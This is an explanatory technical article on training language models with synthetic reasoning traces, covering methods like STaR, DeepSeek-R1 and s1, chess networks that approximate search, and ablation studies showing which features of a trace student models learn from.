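# Training on synthetic reasoning traces: whether models absorb the reasoning into their weights

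## What reasoning traces are and how models are trained on them

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes between a question and its final answer, including intermediate steps, false starts and checks. A trace is synthetic when a model writes it for use as training data. Developers now train language models on large numbers of synthetic traces, mostly about mathematics, code and science, and the resulting models solve problems that earlier ones could not.

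It is less clear what a model learns from this training. It might learn the habit of writing out its steps, a method for solving the problems, or the ability to apply that method without writing the steps, or it might just memorize the training problems. The difference matters to the people who supervise the model because they can read what it writes but cannot easily read what it computes without writing.

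### From weights to written steps

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or groups of digits. In a forward pass, the network runs once through all its layers and turns the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because the number of layers is fixed, each pass can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. Writing down an intermediate result is the obvious way to make it available to later passes.

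A model asked for 47 × 36 could produce 1692 straight away, or it could write 47×30=1410, then 47×6=282, then 1410+282=1692. This written-out reasoning is a chain of thought (CoT), and a recorded chain of thought is a trace. No line is hard, and the last one only requires adding two numbers already in the text.

Training sets the weights in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token across a huge body of general text, which yields a base model. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. Fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, but on examples that pair a question with a good response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from example responses, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *Learning from Partial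 Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) describes the usual order for reasoning models as fine-tuning on traces, then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Often, a smaller "student" model then trains on the outputs of the finished "teacher", a step called distillation.

### The training loss on a trace

Write q for the question and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the trace followed by the answer. Fine-tuning on this example means adjusting the weights θ to lower the quantity

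L(θ) = − [ log p_θ(y₁ | q) + log p_θ(y₂ | q, y₁) + … + log p_θ(y_T | q, y₁, …, y_{T−1}) ]

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total measures how unlikely the model was to write this exact trace and answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) writes the same objective as the log-probability of the steps and answer together, given the question. The question's tokens normally add nothing to the loss, whereas in pretraining every token contributes. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, and Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, both computed the loss only on traces and solutions.

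The loss rewards the model for matching each token of the teacher's trace, whether or not the trace is correct. If the trace contained the error 47×6=292, training would push the model towards 292. The final answer gets no extra weight, so in a trace of five thousand tokens it accounts for only a handful of the thousands of terms in the loss. During this training the model always continues the teacher's text rather than its own, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, apart from seeing any recoveries the teacher wrote down.

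When the model learns to predict 1692 at the end of the trace, 1410 and 282 are already in its context. It can bring the loss close to zero by learning to multiply by 30, multiply by 6 and add. The formula doesn't require it to learn to get from 47 × 36 to 1692 without the steps. It may still gain some of that ability, but only experiments can show whether it does.

A low loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Griot and colleagues trained student models on questions with full traces and on the same questions with only the answers. One student with 9 billion weights reached a lower final loss when trained on answers alone (0.289) than on traces (0.314). But its best answer-only version got 78% of test questions right, compared with 86% for the same training method with traces. Another answer-only version got only 55%.

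### Learning from one's own successes

The earliest of the recipes that matter here needs no outside teacher. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), had thousands of questions with known answers and almost no worked solutions. They let the model write the solutions itself:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples, then have it write steps and an answer for every question in the set.
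2. Keep the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For each failed question, put the right answer into the prompt as a hint and have the model write steps towards it. Keep the ones that arrive, and delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept.
5. Return to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when accuracy stops rising.

Without step 3, the loop would stall, because the model would train only on problems it can already solve and get no training signal from those it can't.

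STaR trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Before training, the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right, even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a version trained on answers alone. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for answer-only training. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8%.

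Most of the method's limits arise because the filter checks only the final answer. On yes-or-no questions, it keeps lucky guesses along with whatever reasoning came before them. When the researchers sampled more randomly to collect more successes, they got more correct answers with wrong steps, and the written arithmetic gradually became meaningless. The model also has to get some answers right at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the training loop even on addition.

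Zelikman and colleagues noted that keeping successes and discarding failures approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. The Chinese company DeepSeek later ran full reinforcement learning at scale. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a base model of 671 billion weights write 16 attempts at each question, and used simple rules to reward a correct final answer and a correct layout. The algorithm then scored each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, then ignoring layout, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, so the model also learns from failed attempts, unlike in STaR.

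Nobody specified what the steps should look like. During training, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach.

### Learning from a teacher

A model that writes good traces can produce training data for other models. Guo and colleagues sampled several responses per question from a partly trained version of their model, kept the correct ones, and threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. That gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. The final set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or roughly 4.3 billion tokens. The mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens.

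DeepSeek used this collection to train DeepSeek-R1 and six smaller students built on the open Qwen and Llama models. The students were fine-tuned on the traces, without reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9%, and the 32-billion-weight one scored 72.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained to write long traces, scored 9.3%. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-weight base model and got 47.0%, so at that size imitating a strong teacher worked better than searching for good reasoning from scratch. The best models have long since passed these early 2025 scores, but the comparisons between training methods still hold.

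Some student models can be trained with far fewer than 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions and used a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, to write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted items and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve. They then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces, until they had 1,000 examples totalling 4.7 million tokens. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers prevented it from stopping and inserted the word "Wait". Training on all 59,000 examples did not improve results substantially further.

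Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used even fewer: 817 problems, chosen from tens of millions for difficulty and variety. They reported 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50% and 57% is about two problems, too few to rank the two recipes. The large jump from so little data is harder to dismiss. Ye and colleagues took this as a sign that the pretrained model already had the ability and needed only a few demonstrations to bring it out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the s1 result the same way.

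Other work points towards more data. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2026) ran over a thousand controlled experiments for the OpenThoughts project, which builds public trace datasets. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples written by the open model QwQ-32B. A Qwen student with 7 billion weights scored 53% on the 2025 AIME after training on these examples, up from 8% before. It averaged 55.3% across 12 tests, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's own 7-billion-weight student. Dataset size alone does not explain the gain, since the same starting model averaged only 42.1% when trained on a rival set of 1.4 million examples.

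In s1, by contrast, 59 times the data hardly helped. The s1 student was more than four times as large and had a stronger starting point, and the OpenThoughts team put much more work into choosing questions. Either could explain the difference, but neither project isolated the cause.

How the reasoning in a trace is written appears to matter as well as the answer it reaches, though it takes other experiments to establish which features a student model picks up. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 although it scored lower on the tests. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none helped significantly. Muennighoff and colleagues graded the traces and solutions in their s1 set and found only 53.6% correct. When they had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the traces for the same 1,000 questions, the student's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

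Openly documented trace datasets from 2026 are of the same order of magnitude as those from 2025. Griot and colleagues, for instance, collected about 283,000 correct traces from one large open teacher model and 282,000 from another. These sizes reflect a research project's budget and don't indicate how much data the leading laboratories use.

### Traces in pretraining and mid-training

Distillation adds traces late, after a model has already learned a great deal. Developers can also add them earlier, while the model is still learning from general text.

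Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, took ordinary web documents and had an existing model write an expert's thoughts about each one. They appended the thoughts to the document and trained on the whole sequence with the usual loss. They compared two models with 8 billion weights, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, that differed only in whether the data included the thoughts. The model trained with thoughts scored 50.1% on GSM8K, against 19.2% for the other, and 46.7% against 26.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It had seen only about a third as many documents. Its advantage grew after later fine-tuning on distilled traces, when it scored 35.2% against 1.0% on AIME 2024.

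The thoughts come after the document, so they cannot help the model predict the document's own tokens. Any gain presumably came from learning to predict the thoughts. In the mid-training runs, one of DeepSeek's distilled student models wrote the thoughts, so the method is partly another form of distillation, using far more text. Four of the five tests in the from-scratch comparison let the model write out its steps, so the scores are mainly evidence about written reasoning.

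Wang and colleagues also tried the method as mid-training. They trained existing pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of augmented text, then fine-tuned them on 350,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. A Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 18.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 5.8% after fine-tuning alone. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, mid-training raised the score from 50.5% to 57.5%. They suspect that Qwen gained less because its pretraining already contained more text of this kind.

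In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) put synthetic thoughts before the original text. They started from the idea that a finished text leaves out the thinking that produced it. One of their examples is an algebra proof that reads, in full, "This is immediate from the definitions." In the synthetic version, the proof comes after a monologue in which an imagined writer recalls the definitions, tries the argument, doubts it, checks it, and concludes that the proof is trivial. With this order, the model learns to predict the text given the thinking, much as it would have to when solving a problem.

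They prepared 150,000 such examples from scientific and mathematical web pages and another 150,000 from US court opinions, then continued pretraining Google's Gemma2-9B on each set separately. The base model scored 65.8% on MMLU. Training on the plain scientific texts raised that to 67.3%, and training on the texts with thoughts raised it to 69.1%. The gap remained at equal numbers of training tokens. Training on the legal texts with thoughts also improved scores on science questions, by 4.3 points over the base model.

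The thoughts came from the instruction-trained version of the same 9-billion-parameter model, so a stronger teacher cannot account for the gain. But part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, because the test prompts contained examples with marked-off thoughts, and only the models trained on thoughts had many such examples in their training data.

Traces also get into pretraining data unintentionally. Guo and colleagues say they built the 14.8-trillion-token pretraining set for DeepSeek's base model from ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but they found pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that the base model may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly, and that its mathematical and code data exposed it to a good deal of reasoning text before reinforcement learning began. Because of this,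 they repeated their reinforcement learning on a Qwen model released before the first public reasoning model. Since then, several developers have shown full traces to users, and projects like OpenThoughts have published millions of them. A web crawl from 2026 very likely contains more traces than the one DeepSeek used.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many trace tokens the strongest models in use were trained on, who or what wrote them, or at which stage of training they were used. DeepSeek gave an exact count of its fine-tuning examples but no figure for model-written text in its pretraining data. OpenAI described the training of o1, its first reasoning model, as large-scale reinforcement learning, but Muennighoff and colleagues note that the company did not share its method. Guha and colleagues write that complete recipes for frontier reasoning models are not public, and that the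 best models often rely on proprietary datasets about which little or nothing is known. Controlled comparisons come almost entirely from open models, most of them with between 1 and 70 billion weights.

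## What it means for reasoning to be in the weights

Whatever a model keeps from training is in its weights, so any reasoning it can do is trivially "in the weights." People who use the phrase usually mean something stronger, but they mean different things. After training on traces, a model could be recalling a memorized answer or trace, writing out reasoning from habit, solving new problems with a procedure it has to write out, or carrying out that same procedure without writing it out. Any of these can produce a good test score.

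### Four outcomes and three probabilities

Write q for the question, z for a trace and a for an answer. Three probabilities tell the outcomes apart:

- p(z | q), the probability that the model writes the trace z after reading the question
- p(a | q, z), the probability that it answers a once z is in its context
- p(a | q, ∅), the probability that it answers a straight after the question, with no trace

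A model that is free to write could reach the same answer through many different traces, so its overall chance of answering a is a sum over all of them:

p_written(a | q) = Σ_z p(z | q) · p(a | q, z)

Suppose a model writes a correct trace for 47 × 36 with probability 0.95 and then answers 1692 with probability 0.99. It gets the product right at least 94% of the time, but its probability of giving the same answer without a trace, p(1692 | q, ∅), could still be 0.9 or 0.05. The network receives different inputs when it answers directly and when it answers after a trace, and nothing in its design makes the two answers agree. The training loss doesn't make them agree either, because it has no term for p(a | q, ∅), so any improvement in answering without a trace is a side effect of training on traces.

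A model that has stored the answer assigns a high p(1692 | q, ∅) because 47 × 36 = 1692 was in its training data. If it has stored the trace instead, p(z | q) is high for that exact text, and the model reaches the answer by reciting it. Neither helps with 47 × 38. The model might answer 1692 again, or repeat the old trace with the 6 changed to an 8 but the 282 (47 × 6) unchanged.

Learning the habit of writing out steps raises p(z | q) for anything laid out like a trace, but it adds no new arithmetic ability. It can still raise the score a lot, because a model that could already compute 47 × 8 = 376 now writes that result down before it has to add. A model that can't do the multiplication will write a tidy trace with a wrong number in it.

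If the model has learned a procedure that works only when it writes out the steps, p(z | q) is high for correct traces on problems outside its training data, and its answer depends on what the trace contains. For example, changing the partial product 282 to 292 in the trace for 47 × 36 should change the answer from 1692 to 1702, whereas a memorized answer would remain 1692.

Silent reasoning makes p(a | q, ∅) high on new problems too. To follow the same procedure, the network would have to compute 1410 and 376 in its activations before reaching 1786. It might use another method, such as estimating the size of the product and working out the last digit separately, and we couldn't tell from the answer alone which method it used.

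| What training left behind | 47 × 36, in the training data | 47 × 38, not in the training data | Writing forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer or trace | 1692 | Usually wrong | 1692 if the model stored the answer itself; wrong on 47 × 38 |
| Habit of writing | Steps in the right layout, as accurate as the model's existing arithmetic | The same | No better than before training |
| Procedure that needs the page | 1692, by correct steps | 1786, by correct steps | Mostly wrong on both |
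| Procedure run silently | 1692 | 1786 | Right on both |

Two-digit multiplication would be too small for a real test. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model with billions of weights could store every product and appear to reason silently. Six-digit numbers would work better because they form 810 billion pairs. A real model would probably also use a mixture of methods. It may recall common products, multiply slightly harder numbers silently, and need to write out the steps for anything longer.

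### A machine that only looks things up

In principle, a machine could pass any test of limited length by looking up stored answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. A machine stores the list on tape. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each further reply, it finds the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far and types the next sentence from one of them. It could do this for the full hour, whatever the questioner typed. Block nevertheless wrote that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance.

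He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He also gave a more everyday example, in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones appears to play brilliant chess but doesn't need to know how to play. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes the argument and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

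Block considered the practical objection that nobody could build the list. He made an admittedly arbitrary estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation might contain 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence.

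That reply works for a definition, but the objection still applies to language models because they are physical objects. Even DeepSeek-R1, with about 7 × 10^11 weights, could not hold a useful fraction of such a table, so a model that did well on every possible conversation would have to compute its replies somehow.

Real tests, though, have only a few dozen to a few thousand questions, often similar to ones in the training data. Block suggested that a much smaller machine might do as well as most people, using a modest number of stored conversations and tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. This hybrid is a more realistic alternative to reasoning in a language model than a table of every possible conversation. It would do well on familiar kinds of question and fail on unusual ones, so a model could work this way and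 still get a high average score.

### A chess network without search

Chess gives a cleaner case than conversation, because the slow procedure is a known algorithm. Strong chess engines search through possible moves, the replies to them, and their own answers to those replies, then compare the resulting positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this search a network could reproduce without searching explicitly. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds of search per move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken about 8,864 days if run sequentially.

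They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the score from the position and the move. The network had 270 million weights and 16 layers. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, without playing out any continuations, and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training scores. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because of this gap. They add that online ratings run well above those from in-person tournaments, and that nobody has tested these networks in long games. The researchers also let Stockfish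 choose the move when the network's top five all scored above 99%. Stockfish's forced wins all carried the same 100% label, so the network could not distinguish a quick checkmate from a slow one and sometimes failed to make progress in won positions.

Even so, the network plays far better than memorized positions could explain. About 15% of the boards in the ordinary test set also appeared in training, mostly from openings, but only 1.33% of those in the puzzle set did. The network still solved 95.4% of the 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish, its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's search-based evaluation.

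A network can approximate the results of search without searching. The network might follow a few continuations inside its layers, or it might have learned a very large number of patterns that tend to go with high scores, such as an exposed king or an undefended queen. With the number of weights held fixed, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with 2 layers to 81.3% with 16, and 32 layers brought no further gain. That fits the idea that the network carries out search step by step across its layers, but depth also helps with recognizing complicated patterns.

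Unfamiliar positions are a better way to separate the two explanations, since search works from any starting position and learned patterns may not. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar 270-million-weight network on Stockfish's best moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, this time against a version of Stockfish adapted to chess variants. Its moves in Chess960 were still legal 99.4% of the time, so what it had learned about how the pieces move carried over, but much of its judgement about which moves were good did not.

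Against opponents on Lichess, the same network had about the same rating in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorized openings and patterns, so shuffling the starting pieces weakens both sides. The tournaments are a better test because Stockfish searches the same way in both games. They count against the idea that the network had fully absorbed search, but they don't rule out a short internal search. Even a search has to judge the positions it reaches, and the network may have judged them badly.

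In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to detect chess concepts from the activations of the original network of Ruoss and colleagues. Accuracy for one concept, a knight on a secure advanced square, was 83.6% on standard positions and 72.4% on Chess960 positions. They interpret the drop as a sign of memorized patterns. This is weaker evidence than the tournaments, because the classifiers were trained only on standard positions and might have failed to transfer to Chess960 even if the network represented the concept equally well there.

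### Slow search as a teacher

Ruoss and colleagues started with a finished engine, whereas expert iteration is a more general scheme in which a slow search and a fast network improve each other. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it using the board game Hex.

Their slow player ran 10,000 simulated games before every move and put more of them into moves that were doing well. The network learned to predict what share of the simulations had started with each move. If n(s, a) is the number of simulations that tried move a from position s, and n(s) is the total, the loss at that position is

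L(s) = − Σ_a [n(s, a) / n(s)] · log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gives to the move. This target keeps more information than the chosen move alone. If the search was torn between two moves, the network loses little by preferring either.

After training on 400,000 positions, the network, without any search, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. The researchers then used the network to steer the search's simulations towards promising moves, and this guided search beat the original in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations instead would have won only 56%. The stronger search then produces better targets for a new network, and the cycle repeats.

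DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used an independently developed version of this method for Go, and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero follows the same approach. Leela's network is therefore a good place to study what a fast network learns from slow search.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found some look-ahead in a chess network. A simple classifier could predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. The network also used this information, because when the researchers overwrote the activations on the square where that later move would land, the probability of the correct immediate move fell by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. They tested about 22,500 puzzles selected because the network solved them and a weaker one did not, so the result shows that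 the network can look ahead, but not how often it relies on doing so. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line of play, with large differences between positions.

A procedure can also run inside a network without determining the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead appeared to work normally in these positions, but the late layers favoured safer moves. Pushing the activations away from that preference led the network to solve 71.7% of the puzzles. So a low value of p(a | q, ∅) doesn't prove that a model lacks a silent procedure, because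 the model may compute the right answer and still output a different one.

For chess, the evidence best supports a mixture of some search-like computation in some positions and a great deal of learned judgement. Further training can also improve on what a network learns by imitation. Miłosz and colleagues trained a later Leela network further by having it play itself without search, and its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% with no loss of playing strength. Another version, trained only on puzzles, made the largest gains in tactics but lost roughly 260 rating points in games, so a model can get better at hard problems with one right answer while getting worse at the wider skill.

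The chess and Hex networks were trained to produce the result of a search without writing anything, so training acted directly on p(a | q, ∅). Training on traces, by contrast, makes the intermediate steps the target and lets the model read them back. STaR runs a loop much like expert iteration, with the model's own successful attempts as the teacher, but it keeps the steps. The version of STaR's model that trained on answers alone is a closer match to the chess network.

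Reasoning can also be partly in the weights and partly written out. The writer Gwern, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, argued that the main use of a model like OpenAI's o1 is to produce training data for its successor. When o1 eventually finds a right answer, its developers can remove the dead ends and keep "a clean transcript to train a more refined intuition". A model trained on such transcripts would have to find the right path without first writing out the wrong ones, so some of the search would have to happen silently or become unnecessary, though the model would still write out the remaining steps.

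### The argument that traces embed reasoning

The argument for expecting trace training to put reasoning into the weights has four premises:

1. Predicting the next step of a trace well requires computing that step.
2. The traces are too many and too varied for a model to store.
3. Training therefore favours a general procedure over a collection of stored examples.
4. A model that computes steps well will need to write fewer of them.

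Without the last premise, the argument stops at a procedure that needs the page.

To predict the end of a line like 47×8=376, a network has to work out the product unless it has already stored it. But a trace breaks a problem into easy steps like this one, and the network may learn those steps without learning what made the problem hard. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) isolates this failure with a task in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write the one that ends at a given goal. During training, the context always contains the correct path so far, so the model can find every point after the first by following the only connection onwards. Choosing the first point requires looking ahead to the goal, and the networks failed to learn that choice, even for new examples of the same kind. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the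 shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Experiments that alter or remove particular parts of a trace can show which parts a student model learns from.

Whether a model could store its traces word for word depends on how large the training set is relative to the number of weights. DeepSeek's set of 4.3 billion tokens has about three tokens for every weight in its smallest student, which makes such storage implausible. The s1 set has 4.7 million tokens, or one for every 6,800 weights in its student, so storage is possible. Even with a large dataset, a model could store common fragments and fill in new numbers, which is close to Block's hybrid machine. Tests for memorization can change a familiar problem, such as by replacing 47 × 36 with 47 × 38, or use problems written after the training data was collected.

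Even if storage is impossible, the model might not learn a general procedure. It could instead learn many shortcuts that work on most of the training problems and on most tests drawn from the same sources. The chess network that slipped from third place to fifth when the back row changed had clearly learned more than a table of positions but less than Stockfish's search. To get evidence about whether a model has learned a general procedure, researchers can test it on problems designed to break likely shortcuts and inspect its activations for the intermediate results the procedure would need.

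The training method gives the least support to the claim that skilled models will write less. A student model that can get from 47 × 36 to 1692 in one step still lowers its loss by writing every line its teacher wrote. In DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, where no teacher fixed the length, the traces grew longer as accuracy rose.

*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that supports the same conclusion. Models were trained to find shortest paths through graphs, using traces that ranged from efficient to deliberately wasteful. With the same total number of training tokens, the longest traces, full of systematic backtracking, produced the most accurate model. The efficient traces came second, and traces of intermediate efficiency came last. Length itself was probably not the cause, since the long traces followed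 a regular pattern that made each next step easier to predict. But the result still gives developers who want accuracy a reason to train on longer traces.

The fixed number of layers also limits how many consecutive steps a model could leave unwritten. To show that trace training teaches a model to reason without writing the steps, an experiment would have to measure p(a | q, ∅), the probability of the answer given the question and no written reasoning, on new problems before and after training and find that it rose. Attempts to remove the steps gradually during training address the related question of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down when developers train it to.

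## Which parts of a trace the student learns from

Training on a thousand traces from the s1 dataset nearly doubled the student's score on a hard mathematics contest, even though only about half of the dataset's traces were correct. So students must learn more from a trace than its true statements. A trace also has an order of steps, behaviours such as checking and backtracking, and a writing style, and the training loss covers every token. To separate the effects of these features, researchers change one feature in a set of traces, train a fresh copy of the student on the altered set, and compare the scores.

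### Altered numbers and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 mathematics traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct answers. This raised the Qwen model's average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%.

The researchers then repeated the training with altered traces. In some sets they changed the content of the steps by using traces with wrong answers, replacing digits with random ones, or removing sentences with words like "wait". In others they changed how the steps fitted together. A second model split each trace into steps, and the researchers shuffled the steps, deleted them or swapped in steps from other problems. They left the written-up solution after each trace unchanged.

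| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All "wait"-type sentences removed | 63.0% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% |

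Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. A few problems can noticeably shift their average scores, because one of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. Training on traces with wrong answers lowered the average by 3.2 points, a third of the gain from training, but three AIME problems account for most of that drop. The contrast still holds on the 500 problems from MATH, where wrong answers lowered the score by 0.6 points and shuffling all the steps lowered it by 7.4.

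The random digits probably did less damage than it seems. If each digit in the line 47×6=282 has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, the original digit survives 30% of the time and is redrawn by chance another 7%. It therefore appears 37% of the time, while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that learned these frequencies perfectly would still rate the right digit as by far the most likely. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally common and the traces contain no usable arithmetic, which would explain the collapse to 2.7%.

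Students trained on traces with broken structure still picked up the style. After training on fully shuffled traces, a student began over 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" with no "Case 1". A student trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used words like "Wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as many tokens, but its average score fell to 53.5%.

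### Traces that end in wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a larger test of wrong answers. They had a 4-billion-weight Qwen model write 16 attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They then trained separate students on each set. Averaged over four student models and two versions of the training loss, traces with wrong answers produced 94.7% of the improvement that traces with right answers did. A 4-billion-weight base model rose from 19.1% to 42.8% with right answers and to 43.2% with wrong ones. An 8-billion-weight Llama model gained less from wrong answers, rising from 17.5% to 26.7%, compared with 29.2% with right ones.

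The students did not simply memorize the answers. Yu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-weight student on problems paired only with wrong answers, and its accuracy on those same problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. The gains also don't seem to come from learning new facts about the problems. Larger students improved about as much from training on problems they could already solve as from training on a random selection. Training on science questions raised the 4-billion-weight student's mathematics average to 44.6%, or to 43.7% when all the science answers were wrong.

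The paper's Behavioral Hypothesis is that students mainly learn to organize what they already know into long, structured derivations. The results fit this explanation, but the students were mostly base models with low starting scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to lay out an answer and finish it. We'd expect either kind of learning to produce a jump in mathematics scores after training on science.

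The wrong traces also came from a competent teacher. Yu and colleagues note that many were nearly right, with an error in the arithmetic or an index, so their result provides little evidence about traces whose reasoning has broken down completely.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) first compared training on human-written solutions with training on traces by Gemma-2-27B, sorted by whether the final answer was right. The student in most of the comparisons was a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. On GSM8K, with 594 training examples of each kind, it scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after traces with right answers and 40% after traces with wrong answers. On MATH, the scores were 17%, 23% and 19%, in the same order.

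So training on traces that all end in wrong answers can work better than training on correct human solutions, though the human solutions are a weak baseline. Before any fine-tuning, the same student already scored 17% on MATH when the prompt included four worked examples. The reported scores are also each student's highest test score at any point in training, so they are all inflated.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that a student learns more easily from model-written text because it is closer to what the student would write itself. Human solutions had a starting loss of 0.86, compared with about 0.57 for the synthetic traces. Paraphrasing the human solutions with the 27-billion-weight model raised the student's MATH score from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-weight student's from 30% to 37%. But the paraphrases were only slightly more predictable than the originals, with a perplexity of 3.87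 instead of 4.00, so something else, such as clearer wording, may have helped.

A trace can be easy for the student to predict and still teach it badly. The researchers also had the teacher write thoroughly flawed traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The starting loss on these was 0.59, about the same as on the good traces, but a student trained only on them scored 8% on MATH, below the 12% it scored with no training and no examples. When a quarter of the traces were flawed, it scored 18%.

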